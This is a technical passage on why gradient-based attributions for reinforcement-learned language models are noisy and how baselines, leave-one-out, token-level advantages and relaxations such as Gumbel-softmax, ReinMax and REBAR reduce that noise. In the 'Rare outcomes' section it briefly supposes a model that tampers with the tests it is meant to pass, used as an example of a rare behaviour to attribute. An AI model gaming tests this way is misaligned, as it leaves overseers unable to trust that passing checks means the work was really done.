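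Gradient noise can be measured more cleanly in simulated control tasks, because trajectories there take little compute to generate. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compares gradient estimates with a reference computed from about two million trajectories. The noise scale, a measure of noise relative to signal, grew with the number of steps in the task and was also larger in the more complex of the domains tested.

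*When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how large the noise is in a language model. Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained on mathematics with GRPO, a common method that samples a group of responses to each question and compares each outcome with the group's average. Each update used between 64 and 4,096 questions, with 8 responses per question. As the number of questions grows, the length of the measured gradient should stay the same if it is mostly signal, but shrink as one over the square root of that number if it is mostly noise, which gives a slope of −0.5 on logarithmic axes. The slope from 64 to 1,024 questions was −0.468, so even an average over 8,192 responses was mostly noise.

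The decline flattened only in the largest batches. Going from 2,048 to 4,096 questions reduced the gradient's length to 0.823 of its previous value, where pure noise would have given 0.707. On the simple assumption that the squared length is a fixed signal plus noise that halves with each doubling of the batch, noise still accounted for nearly half of it at 4,096 questions, or 32,768 responses. The gradient's length is an indirect measure of noise, and the runs with different batch sizes did not produce identical models. The conditions favoured a clear signal, though, because the researchers had removed questions that the model always or never solved, prioritised those it solved about half the time, and used a method that subtracts a baseline.

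Another way to measure the noise is to repeat an estimate with fresh samples. *GradAlign* (2026) used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math-Instruct to compute how closely the gradients from training problems aligned with the gradient from a validation set, then repeated the calculation with a different random seed. The correlation between the two sets of results was 0.30 with 32 samples per problem, 0.49 with 128 and 0.79 with 512.

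Ordinary supervised training has a much higher signal-to-noise ratio than reinforcement learning, which *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining* (2026) attributes partly to the fixed coefficient on every token. In supervised training, the text is given and each token's log-probability counts fully. In reinforcement learning, a random outcome determines the coefficient. The same contrast explains why attribution methods that hold a chain fixed look so stable, since they give the same answer every time for that chain.

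### Rare outcomes

Suppose the outcome is 1 when the model does something unusual, such as tampering with the tests it is supposed to pass, and 0 otherwise. If this happens in one rollout in 1,000, the other 999 contribute exactly zero to the estimate for every unit in the model. With 100 rollouts, there is about a 90% chance that the behaviour never appears, in which case every unit's attribution is zero, whether or not the unit helps produce the behaviour.

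Suppose the behaviour in the toy case were rarer, with a probability of 0.0015 when the decisive token is 1 and 0.0005 when it is 0, instead of 0.9 and 0.3. The token would still triple the probability, but the true derivative would fall to 0.00025. The standard deviation per rollout would fall only to 0.016, which is 63 times the signal. Adding the 999 irrelevant tokens would raise it to 0.5, or 2,000 times the signal. For a given relative effect, the signal shrinks in proportion to the behaviour's frequency, while the noise shrinks only in proportion to the square root of that frequency. *h1* (2025) derives a matching rule for problems that require a long series of correct steps. When success is rare, the squared signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to the number of samples multiplied by the probability of success.

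If the behaviour appears once in 1,000 rollouts, the estimate for each unit is the derivative of that one chain's log-probability, divided by 1,000. The method is then attributing a single fixed text, including its accidental wording, so two researchers who each found one example could get quite different lists of units.

Very common outcomes cause a different problem. *SPEED-RL* (2025) points out that a question's gradient is exactly zero when the model's pass rate is 0% or 100%, so a training run can drop the question. The raw estimator is reliably zero only at 0%. At 100%, the outcome is always 1, so each rollout's estimate is the sum of its scores. With 1,000 coin-flip tokens, this sum has a standard deviation of 15.8 around a true gradient of zero. Subtracting a baseline removes this noise.

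Dropping these questions is also a bigger problem in attribution than in training. A unit's average effect over a whole task has to include the questions where it has no effect, and leaving them out makes the average too large. A zero gradient at a pass rate of 100% may be another case of the flat-gradient problem.

### Differences between questions and between chains

Attributions for a whole task vary for two reasons. First, a unit's true attribution differs from question to question, since a unit that helps with geometry may do nothing for algebra. Second, the estimate for any one question depends on which chains the model samples.

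The second kind of variation shows up even in plain accuracy. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models on the same mathematics questions with 20 random seeds and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. Results varied most on sets of 30 and 40 questions. The upper figure looks more like a full range than a standard deviation, because independent draws on 30 questions cannot give a standard deviation above about 9 points. But even 5 points is a lot when the model and questions have not changed. An attribution multiplies these unstable outcomes by the unstable sums of scores.

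Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance of the true attribution between questions, and $\sigma_w^2$ the average variance between single-rollout estimates within one question. If a researcher samples $n$ questions and $m$ rollouts for each, the average over all of them has a variance of

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{g}) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nm}$$

*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) proves the equivalent formula for weight gradients. Rollouts for a fixed question are independent, so averaging $m$ of them divides the variance they contribute by $m$. Averaging over $n$ independent questions then divides the total variance by $n$.

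The first term reflects the model and the task. Even with unlimited rollouts, the geometry unit would matter for some questions and not for others, and a researcher would want to report this variation instead of averaging it away. It becomes a source of error only when she generalises from her $n$ questions to others like them. The second term is pure estimation noise and would vanish with enough rollouts.

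It is easy to mistake sampling noise for real differences between questions. Suppose the unit has a true attribution of 0.15 on half of the questions and zero on the rest, and each chain contains 1,000 coin-flip tokens. The true attributions have a standard deviation of 0.075 between questions, but with 32 rollouts per question, the estimates have a standard deviation of about 2.2. Nearly all of the variation in a plot of these estimates would come from sampling, even though the unit would seem to help strongly on some questions and hurt strongly on others.

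According to the formula, a fixed total number of rollouts gives the least variance when each rollout uses a different question, because the first term shrinks only with $n$. Choi and colleagues tested this on Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO by comparing one rollout per question with eight, keeping the total the same and using a fixed baseline for each question. Eight rollouts per question gave noisier gradients at all 20 training steps, and the gap was wider when the questions came from several domains instead of mathematics alone. They measured variance with a proxy built from running averages that the training algorithm already keeps, but computed it the same way for both arrangements.

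Sampling one rollout per question gives the best estimate of the average attribution, but it can't separate the variance between rollouts from the variance between questions. With $m \geq 2$ rollouts per question, the spread among rollouts for the same question estimates $\sigma_w^2$, and subtracting $\sigma_w^2/m$ from the variance of the question averages estimates $\sigma_b^2$. In the example, $\sigma_w^2/m$ is about 4.69 and $\sigma_b^2$ is only 0.006. With 100 questions, the estimate of $\sigma_b^2$ would typically be off by about 0.7, over a hundred times its true value.

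## Reducing the noise with baselines and control variates

A baseline is a number subtracted from every outcome. If the model always answers a question correctly, a baseline of 1 removes all the noise. A baseline also helps when outcomes vary, as long as it is a reasonable guess at them.

### Why a baseline leaves the average unchanged

Write $S$ for the sum of a rollout's scores with respect to one unit's gate. With a baseline $b$, the rollout contributes $(R-b)S$ instead of $RS$. The average does not change:

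$$\mathbb{E}[(R-b)S] = \mathbb{E}[RS] - b\,\mathbb{E}[S]$$

$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \sum_\tau p(\tau)\,\frac{\partial \log p(\tau)}{\partial z} = \frac{\partial}{\partial z}\sum_\tau p(\tau) = \frac{\partial}{\partial z}\,1 = 0$$

The proof assumes that $b$ is independent of the tokens whose scores it multiplies. $b$ may depend on the question, other rollouts, or the text before a given token. Statisticians call $bS$ a control variate, a quantity with a known average that one subtracts from an estimate to cancel some of its noise.

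In the one-token toy case, the average outcome is 0.6. If we use that as the baseline, $b = 0.6$, a right answer counts as +0.4 and a wrong one as −0.6, so the four kinds of rollout contribute +0.2, −0.3, −0.2 and +0.3 instead of +0.5, 0, −0.5 and 0. The average contribution is still 0.15, but the standard deviation falls from 0.36 to 0.19.

The baseline helps less in a long chain. It reduces the variance contributed by each of the 999 irrelevant tokens from 0.15 to $\mathrm{Var}(R)\,\mathrm{Var}(s_t) = 0.24 \times 0.25 = 0.06$, so the standard deviation for 1,000 tokens falls from 12.2 to 7.7. This is a useful gain, equivalent to sampling 2.5 times as many rollouts, but the noise is still about fifty times the signal and still grows with the square root of the chain's length.

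### The best constant differs between units

Since $b$ doesn't affect the average, the least noisy constant is the one that minimises $\mathbb{E}[(R-b)^2S^2]$. Setting the derivative, $-2\,\mathbb{E}[(R-b)S^2]$, to zero gives

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}[S^2R]}{\mathbb{E}[S^2]}$$

*On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) describes the optimal constant baseline $b^*$ as the average reward $R$ weighted by squared gradient magnitudes $S^2$. It equals the plain average only when $S^2$ and $R$ are uncorrelated. Any other constant $b$ adds $\mathbb{E}[S^2](b-b^*)^2$ to the variance, a special case of a result that Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2001) proved in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*. If $b^*$ is positive, a baseline above $2b^*$ therefore gives a higher variance than using no baseline.

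Subtracting the average outcome can make the gradient estimate noisier than using no baseline. In the one-token case, raising the logit from 0 to 2 makes the model draw the token 1 in 88% of rollouts and answer correctly in 83%. The score is 0.12 for the common token and −0.88 for the rare one. The rare token therefore contributes most of the squared score, and the model is right only 30% of the time after it. The best baseline is 0.37, which gives the estimate a standard deviation of 0.14, compared with 0.19 for no baseline and 0.21 for the average outcome.

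Suppose a second unit affects only irrelevant tokens, of which there are hundreds. Its squared scores are unrelated to the outcome, so its best baseline is the average outcome of 0.83, and no single constant is best for both units.

This is hard to use in reinforcement learning because the gradient has billions of components. The usual compromise weights each outcome by the squared length of the whole gradient, which Li, Xu and colleagues consider too much computation for a language model. Their method instead uses the formula for logit gradients, which takes little compute, and gives each token position a separate baseline. With groups of 4 responses, it matched the performance of groups of 32.

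Giving each unit its own baseline is easier in attribution because the backward pass already computes one number $S$ per unit for each rollout, so the baselines take only a little extra arithmetic. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradients with Parameter-Based Exploration Based on Optimal Vector Baseline*, proved for a related algorithm that separate baselines for the components of a gradient give less variance than one shared baseline. The researcher should estimate each $b^*$ from rollouts other than the one it will multiply. With few rollouts, that estimate is noisy, and the plain average is probably safer for units that are active throughout the chain.

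### Using the other rollouts as the baseline

Nobody knows the average outcome in advance, but the other rollouts for the same question provide an estimate of it. With $m$ rollouts, the leave-one-out baseline for rollout $i$ is

$$b_i = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

Because rollout $i$ is independent of the others, the proof above still applies. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019) recommended this in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, and language model researchers call it RLOO. It requires no extra samples or models.

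The average of $(R_i - b_i)S_i$ over the $m$ rollouts is exactly the sample covariance between the outcome and the score, so a unit gets credit if the outcome tends to be higher in the rollouts where its score is higher.

Estimating the baseline adds some noise. In the 1,000-token case with $m$ rollouts, it multiplies the variance by about $m/(m-1)$, so the standard deviation per rollout is 8.3 with eight rollouts, compared with 7.7 for a known baseline. With two rollouts it is 11.0, still below the raw estimator's 12.2.

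Leave-one-out needs at least two rollouts per question, but Choi and colleagues found that one rollout per question gives the least noisy average over a task. Attribution can avoid this conflict because the model's weights never change. A researcher can estimate each question's success rate once, by sampling without backward passes, and use it as a fixed baseline for later rollouts. Each setting of the gate needs a separate estimate.

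### What GRPO's division does to an attribution

Integrated Policy Gradient takes its group-relative advantages from GRPO, which has a ready-made baseline. For each rollout, GRPO subtracts the average outcome of the whole group, including that rollout, from the rollout's outcome, then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$. Every token in the rollout gets the result as its advantage.

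*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that subtracting the group mean gives the leave-one-out result multiplied by $(G-1)/G$, where $G$ is the group size. With groups of eight, every attribution is therefore 12.5% too small. This can change rankings only if the groups differ in size, and multiplying by $G/(G-1)$ corrects it.

The division is a bigger problem because it multiplies attributions by a factor that differs between questions. Within one question the factor is the same for every unit, so the ranking stays the same. For a question that the model solves with probability $p$, the factor approaches $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in large groups, which is 2 for a question solved half the time and about 4.6 for one solved 5% or 95% of the time.

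An average over questions can therefore rank units in the wrong order. Suppose the model solves half of the questions 50% of the time and the other half 95% of the time. Unit A raises accuracy at a rate of 0.10 on the first half only, and unit B at a rate of 0.06 on the second half only. Bay and Yearick's formulas then give these averages, before the small correction for $(G-1)/G$:

| | True average | Divided by σ, groups of 8 | Divided by σ, groups of 32 |
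|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0.050 | 0.093 | 0.098 |
| Unit B | 0.030 | 0.074 | 0.118 |

The ranking is still correct with groups of eight, because many groups on the easier questions are unanimous and contribute nothing, but it is wrong with groups of 32. A researcher who sampled more rollouts to be careful would therefore get a wrong ranking that looked more stable than the correct one.

The division also undermines methods that add up slopes along a path from removed to intact. The model's accuracy changes along the path, so $\sigma$ changes too, and each slope gets a different weight. Bay and Yearick note that in the large-group limit, GRPO follows the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of that of $p$. In the earlier example, removing a unit lowers accuracy from 0.83 to 0.60, so the divided slopes would add up to 0.52 instead of 0.23. The result is a legitimate quantity, but it is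 not $\Delta_i$ and nobody can check it directly against an ablation. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion for training: the division biases the expected advantage in a way that depends on the current model. Without the division, the expected advantage is proportional to the true one.

The reweighting is substantial on real data. Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with Llama-3.1-8B's solve rates over 64 attempts. In the large-group limit, problems solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time contributed 13.9% of the total gradient without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulated training run with groups of eight, their share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

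When outcomes are graded, for example by a separate model that scores each chain, there is a further risk that the grader's noise counts as much as a real success. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) points out that dividing by $\sigma$ gives every group with any variation the same total weight, however small the variation is. If seven of eight rollouts receive the same grade and the eighth receives 0.01 more, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35 each, just as if it alone had been correct. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) observes that with groups of two, the advantages depend only on which rollout has the higher grade, not on the size of the difference.

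These choices may matter less in training. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) changed the normalisation and baseline one at a time in 80-step runs on a model with a billion parameters, and found little effect. The variant that removed both the division by $\sigma$ and GRPO's division by chain length reached accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 with two seeds, against 0.526 for the standard method. But training can work with a reweighted gradient as long as steps along it generally increase the reward, whereas in attribution the gradient is itself the result, so there seems to be no good reason to keep either division.

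### Groups that all agree

If every rollout in a group has the same outcome, subtracting the group's average leaves zero, and every unit gets zero credit. For 0/1 outcomes this happens with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

At 80% accuracy with groups of three, the probability that a group is unanimous is $0.512 + 0.008 = 0.52$, so more than half of the groups carry no signal. Larger groups help only gradually. On Big-Math, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups would be unanimous at a group size of 8 and 17% at a group size of 64. For 11.2% of the problems, the model's 64 attempts were all correct or all wrong, so a larger group would help little on those.

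The training method DAPO discards unanimous groups and samples replacements until it has enough mixed ones. Doing this in attribution would inflate the results, as dropping whole questions does. If 48% of the groups on a question are mixed and the rest contribute zero, averaging only the mixed groups gives a result about 2.1 times too large. For a question solved half the time, the result is only 1.3 times too large, so discarding unanimous groups also reweights questions.

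Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyse the same selection in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*. They prove that, among mixed groups, the group-relative advantage is on average too low for questions the model usually gets wrong and too high for questions it usually gets right. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove this error. The theorem is narrower than the title, because it applies only after unanimous groups are excluded, and the error averages zero over all groups.

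With a fixed baseline, a group of rollouts still contributes to the estimate when all of them are correct or all are wrong. If the researcher already knows that the model solves a question 80% of the time, three correct rollouts each contribute $0.2\,S$ instead of nothing. In a long chain, a fixed baseline reduces the variance by about a third compared with leave-one-out in groups of three.

Another remedy for groups in which every answer is wrong is to keep a correct chain in reserve. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues do this in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, where they tune a prompt to increase the logarithm of a model's accuracy. The gradient of log accuracy is the average score of the correct chains. For each question, the method stores one correct chain and samples a new chain, which replaces the stored one if it is also correct. It then subtracts $\beta$ times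 the new chain's score from the stored chain's score, where $\beta$ is the share of new chains that were correct on the other questions in the batch. The subtracted term averages zero, so it is a control variate.

When the new chain is correct, the two chains are the same and the estimate shrinks to $(1-\beta)S$. The noise therefore disappears as accuracy approaches 100%. The method needs an extra backward pass for each incorrect chain. With the control variate, accuracy after training rose from 67.8% to 72.8% on the 27 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, and from 72.8% to 74.7% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K.

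The method transfers less well to attribution than these gains suggest. It targets log accuracy, which gives a question solved 5% of the time twenty times the weight of one that is always solved, so each question's result has to be multiplied by its accuracy to recover the original target. On easy questions, an ordinary baseline does at least as well. If the scores of right and wrong chains are about equally spread, an ordinary baseline applied to the same target has about 30% less variance at 80% accuracy. On hard questions, the stored chain guarantees a signal, but the attribution would depend on that one chain, which would have the same score on every repetition. In training, the chain gets a new score each time because the weights change.

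### Credit for individual tokens

Every method so far multiplies irrelevant tokens by the same number as decisive ones. A token's advantage is the expected outcome after it minus the expected outcome before it, which is zero for an irrelevant token.

In the toy case, the expected outcome is 0.6 before the first token and either 0.9 or 0.3 after it. The advantage is +0.3 for the token 1, whose score is +0.5, and −0.3 for the token 0, whose score is −0.5. Both products are exactly 0.15. The other 999 advantages are zero, so the standard deviation is zero whatever the length:

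| Number that multiplies each token's score | Standard deviation, 1 token | Standard deviation, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.36 | 12.2 |
| Outcome minus 0.6 | 0.19 | 7.7 |
| Outcome minus its expected value just before the token | 0.19 | 6.1 |
| Probability of a correct answer given the chain, minus 0.6 | 0 | 4.7 |
| Exact advantage of the token | 0 | 0 |

The large gain in a long chain thus comes from knowing which tokens matter. Even a perfect running prediction of the outcome, used as a baseline, reduces 7.7 only to 6.1, because the randomness in the final answer still multiplies every token's term. The gain could be considerable in real chains too. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) measured how much each reasoning step changed a model's chance of solving MATH problems, and found that most steps changed it little or not at all.

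The easiest improvement, shown in the fourth row of the table, is to score a chain by the probability of a correct answer instead of by a sampled answer. Tang, Wang and Munos (2025) prove in *Learning to chain-of-thought with Jensen's evidence lower bound* that this substitution never increases the variance if the direct part is included. It works only if the correct answer has a single known form, which excludes outcomes such as passing a set of software tests. It also helps little if the chain nearly states the answer before the model gives it, because the probability is then already close to 0 or 1.

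The zero in the last row is partly luck, because it depends on the decisive token being a coin flip. At a logit of 2, the common token contributes 0.01 and the rare one 0.47, so even exact advantages leave a standard deviation of 0.15. An exact sum over the alternative next tokens removes this remainder:

$$\sum_k \frac{\partial p(k)}{\partial z}\,Q(k)$$

Here $Q(k)$ is the expected outcome if the model writes token $k$ next. The result doesn't depend on which token the model draws. One forward pass gives all the probabilities but not the values $Q(k)$, and a vocabulary has many thousands of tokens.

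### Learning the missing values

One could train a separate network to predict $Q$. To keep its errors from biasing the result, one can use its prediction $\phi(k)$ only as an action-dependent baseline, subtracting $\phi$ of the sampled token from the outcome and adding back the exact sum with $\phi$ in place of $Q$. Other control variates use a relaxation, a smooth substitute for sampling the token.

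Several papers reported large gains from action-dependent baselines in simulated robot control. In *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) split the variance of the estimate at each step into noise from later events, from the choice of action, and from the situation the agent has reached. The baseline affects only the noise from the choice of action. When they used the full return as the learning signal, the noise from later events was so much larger that even a perfect action-dependent baseline would hardly have helped. The learned action-dependent baselines did not significantly improve on ordinary ones, which depend only on the situation.

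The earlier gains came from details of the code. One implementation divided the main term by its standard deviation but not the correction meant to keep the estimate unbiased. Another fitted the baseline to the same batch it was subtracted from, so a flexible enough network could shrink the signal to nothing. A third used a poorly trained value function for comparison, and almost any baseline would have looked good beside it. The first two flaws biased the estimate, which helped training on some tasks but would introduce errors into an attribution.

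Tucker and colleagues suspected that tasks with a single critical decision might be different, and a chain of thought with one decisive token resembles such a task. But in the toy case with a constant baseline, the decisive token contributes only 0.04 to a total variance of 60, and an action-dependent baseline reduces the variance from the other 999 tokens no more than an ordinary one does.

An ordinary value model, or critic, like the one used in reinforcement learning with PPO, predicts the expected outcome from the text so far. Subtracting this prediction from the actual outcome as a baseline keeps the attribution correct on average, even if the prediction is poor. Using the difference between two successive predictions as the advantage reduces the noise much more, but any error in the predictions becomes an error in the attribution.

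Kazemnejad and colleagues measured those errors for a model with 7 billion parameters by comparing the predictions of PPO's value network with values estimated from 256 fresh rollouts at each reasoning step. The network came within 0.05 of these estimates at most about 65% of the time. Given five possible next steps, it picked the best one only slightly more often than chance. Its predictions also became less accurate later in the chain. Yet its explained variance, the standard check on such networks, was between 0.7 and 0.9, which would normally count as good. A network can score well on this check by learning which questions are hard, but accurate advantages depend on learning which steps matter.

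### Measuring the values with fresh rollouts

Instead of using a value network, VinePPO samples $K$ continuations of a partial chain from the model and averages their outcomes. The difference between the averages at two successive points is an advantage estimate, and the resulting gradient is unbiased for any $K \geq 1$. To save computation, VinePPO computes these averages only at the boundaries between reasoning steps and gives all tokens within a step the same advantage.

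With nine continuations per point, these estimates were within 0.05 of the true value 70% to 90% of the time. Each VinePPO training iteration took up to twice as long as PPO's for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for a smaller one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy about 1.5 and 3 times faster overall.

The arithmetic is less favourable for attribution. If we divide the toy chain's 1,000 tokens into 50 steps and sample nine continuations from the start of each, the standard deviation for one rollout falls from 7.7 to about 3.1, but the continuations contain as many tokens as 230 complete chains. Using the same number of tokens for 230 ordinary rollouts with a constant baseline would give a standard error of about 0.5.

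This happens because the 49 irrelevant steps each get a small random advantage instead of zero, and these add up. Sampling continuations compares better if the answer is settled early in the chain, because continuations from later points then nearly all agree. The same is true if backward passes are the bottleneck, since continuations don't need any and the same advantages can be reused for every unit in the model. An exact sum needs even more sampling. If a fifth of the tokens are uncertain, running nine continuations for each of the two leading alternatives at those tokens takes 3,600 continuations per chain.

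*Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2020) presents an unbiased estimator that covers the alternatives at one position with less computation by never drawing the same option twice. This helps when a few tokens share most of the probability, but it saves very little for complete chains, because two independent chains of several hundred tokens are hardly ever identical.

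## Replacing sampling with something differentiable

Another family of methods replaces the random draw with a smooth substitute, so that ordinary backpropagation can run from the outcome back through the text. The resulting gradients can be much less noisy than those from the score-function estimator, but they are often gradients of a different function from the one the researcher wants to explain.

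### Separating the noise from the model

The approach works for continuous random numbers. Suppose a program draws $x$ from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation 1, and the outcome is $x^2$. The program can instead draw noise $\varepsilon$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which doesn't depend on $\mu$, and compute $x = \mu + \varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ held fixed, the outcome is a smooth function of $\mu$ with derivative $2(\mu + \varepsilon)$. The average of this derivative over draws is $2\mu$, which is the derivative of the expected outcome, $\mu^2 + 1$. The technique is called reparameterization, and its derivative is called pathwise because it follows the path from $\mu$ through $x$ to the outcome.

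At $\mu = 1$, the true derivative is 2. The pathwise estimate has a standard deviation of 2. The score-function estimate, $x^2\varepsilon$, has a standard deviation of about 5.5, so it needs 7.5 times as many draws for the same precision. Grathwohl, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *Backpropagation through the Void*, attribute the pathwise estimate's lower variance to its use of the outcome's slope, since the score-function estimate uses only the outcome's value.

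The Gumbel-max trick separates the noise from the model for tokens too. For each token $k$ in the vocabulary, the computer draws a number $v_k$ uniformly between 0 and 1, turns it into Gumbel noise $G_k = -\ln(-\ln v_k)$, and picks the token with the highest total:

$$a = \arg\max_k\,(u_k/T + G_k)$$

The chance that a token wins is exactly its softmax probability at temperature $T$. Suppose two tokens have logits of 2 and 1, the temperature is 1, and the noise values are 0.3 and 0.9. The totals are 2.3 and 1.9, so the first token wins.

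If a unit raises the second logit by 0.01, the second total becomes 1.91 and the first token is still chosen. With the noise held fixed, the derivative of the token is still zero almost everywhere, as it was for a random point on a line. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses the trick to choose the next reaction in a simulation. Because the same problem arises there, it replaces the argmax with a softmax.

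### Gumbel-softmax

Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, made that replacement for neural networks. At a sampling temperature of 1, each token gets a weight

$$y_k = \frac{\exp\big((u_k + G_k)/\lambda\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((u_j + G_j)/\lambda\big)}$$

where $\lambda$ is the relaxation temperature. The next step of the model then reads a blend of all the token embeddings, weighted by $y$, instead of the embedding of one token. For the totals of 2.3 and 1.9, the weights are 60% and 40% at $\lambda = 1$, and 98% and 2% at $\lambda = 0.1$. Since the weights change smoothly with the logits, backpropagation can pass through them to any unit in the model.

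Lowering $\lambda$ makes the blend more like a real token but the gradient noisier. Consider a token that is 1 or 0 with equal probability, and let the outcome be the weight on 1. The true derivative with respect to the token's logit is 0.25:

| Relaxation temperature $\lambda$ | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.215 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.248 | 0.59 |
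| 0.01 | 0.250 | 2.0 |

At low temperatures, most draws have a slope close to zero, and the few near a tie have a very large one. When the temperature is low enough for the relaxed estimate to be nearly right, it is noisier than the score-function estimate, which has a standard deviation of 0.25 on this problem, or zero with a baseline of one half.

Jang and colleagues start training at a high temperature and gradually lower it to a small value above zero. In a model of handwritten digits with 20 ten-way random variables, they reached a loss of 101.5, compared with 110.6 for the score-function estimator. Their network could adapt to blends because it trained on them from the start. But when a researcher attributes the answers of a finished language model, the weights are fixed, and the model has to process blends that it may never have been trained on.

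### Straight-through gradients and blends the model never reads

The straight-through estimator keeps the real token. The model draws a token and continues from it as usual, and the outcome's derivative travels back to the token's embedding. At that point, the method pretends that the token changes at the same rate as its probability:

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial z} \approx \frac{\partial R}{\partial a}\cdot\frac{\partial p}{\partial z}$$

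*Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) traces the straight-through estimator to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton and calls it clearly biased. A variant by Jang and colleagues uses the discrete token in the forward pass and the Gumbel-softmax derivative in the backward pass.

Although the model now reads only real text, the estimate still depends on the model's response to blends, because $\partial R/\partial a$ measures how $R$ would change if the token's embedding moved slightly towards another token's.

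A small example shows the size of the resulting error. Let the token $a$ be 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. This probability changes with the token's logit at a rate of $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. Suppose the outcome is $a$ in one model and $a^2$ in another. These functions agree on both real tokens, so the two models have the same average outcome, 0.9, and the same true derivative, 0.09. The slope of $a$ is always 1, so straight-through correctly gives 0.09 for the first model. The slope of $a^2$ is 2 at the token 1 and 0 at the token 0, so straight-through gives an average of $0.9 \times 2 \times 0.09 = 0.162$ for the second.

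Other functions that agree on the real tokens do worse:

| Outcome | True derivative | Straight-through | ReinMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| $a^2$ | 0.09 | 0.162 | 0.09 |
| $a^3$ | 0.09 | 0.243 | 0.135 |
| $6a - 5a^2$ | 0.09 | −0.27 | 0.09 |

In the last row, a unit that raises the outcome would appear to lower it.

*Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) traces the error in straight-through gradients to a first-order approximation. The true gradient depends on the difference in outcome between two tokens, and straight-through estimates that difference by extending a straight line from the token the model drew. The paper's method, ReinMax, averages the slopes at the two tokens without having to evaluate both in the same run. This is exact when the outcome is a quadratic function of the blend, but not when it is cubic.

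ReinMax is also noisier than straight-through. Wang and Bui (2026), in *Beyond ReinMax*, measured a standard deviation of 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for straight-through in a small image model with discrete internal variables. They propose less noisy variants, but in practice these have more bias than ReinMax.

There is no reason to expect a language model to be quadratic between two embeddings. The blend passes through dozens of layers, and training on real text doesn't directly constrain what the model does halfway between "yes" and "no". Two models could therefore assign the same probability to every text and still receive different attributions. That might be acceptable for some questions about a network's internals, but an attribution of the expected outcome should depend only on chains that the model can generate.

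Relaxation is also hard to apply in practice. The outcome must be differentiable, which rules out outcomes such as whether an answer passes a set of software tests. A real chain ends when the model draws a particular token, and it is unclear whether a blended chain should stop at a position where that token makes up 30% of the blend.

### REBAR and RELAX

A relaxation can still be useful as a control variate. Tucker, Mnih and colleagues (2017), in *REBAR*, combined it with the score-function estimator in a way that removes the bias. For one token, the estimate is

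$$\big(R - c(\tilde{x})\big)\frac{\partial \log p(a)}{\partial z} + \frac{\partial c(x)}{\partial z} - \frac{\partial c(\tilde{x})}{\partial z}$$

Here $x$ is the set of noisy totals that produced the token $a$, and $\tilde{x}$ is a second set, drawn at random from the sets that would have produced the same token. In the earlier example, the second set might be 3.1 and 0.4, but its second total could never be higher than its first. The function $c$ is the outcome the model would get from the blended token, multiplied by an adjustable factor.

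All the terms containing $c$ cancel on average. One can compute the average of $c$ over all possible totals directly, or by first drawing a token and then drawing totals that fit it. Both methods give the same average and hence the same derivative. The direct method gives the second term of the formula, and the two-stage method gives the parts containing $\tilde{x}$, with the opposite sign. The behavior of $c$ on blends therefore affects only the noise, and REBAR would average 0.09 for all four outcomes in the table. If the outcome also depends directly on the unit, the researcher adds the direct part separately, as with the plain score-function estimator.

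Tucker and colleagues demonstrated the difference on a problem with one random bit $b$, where the aim was to minimise the average of $(b - 0.45)^2$. The best solution is to choose 0 every time. Training with the Gumbel-softmax estimator converged to a random mixture of 0 and 1, while training with the unbiased estimators converged to the best solution. In larger experiments on handwritten characters, REBAR generally had the lowest variance among the unbiased methods, although each step took twice as much computation as a learned baseline.

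Grathwohl and colleagues object that REBAR relies on "essentially undefined behavior", because it evaluates a function meant for discrete inputs on continuous ones. Their method, RELAX, uses the same formula but lets $c$ be a small neural network, trained to make the estimate less noisy. The outcome then doesn't have to be differentiable, so it could be whether a test passes or fails. On a harder version of the one-bit problem, where the two possible losses are 0.249 and 0.251, RELAX learned fastest.

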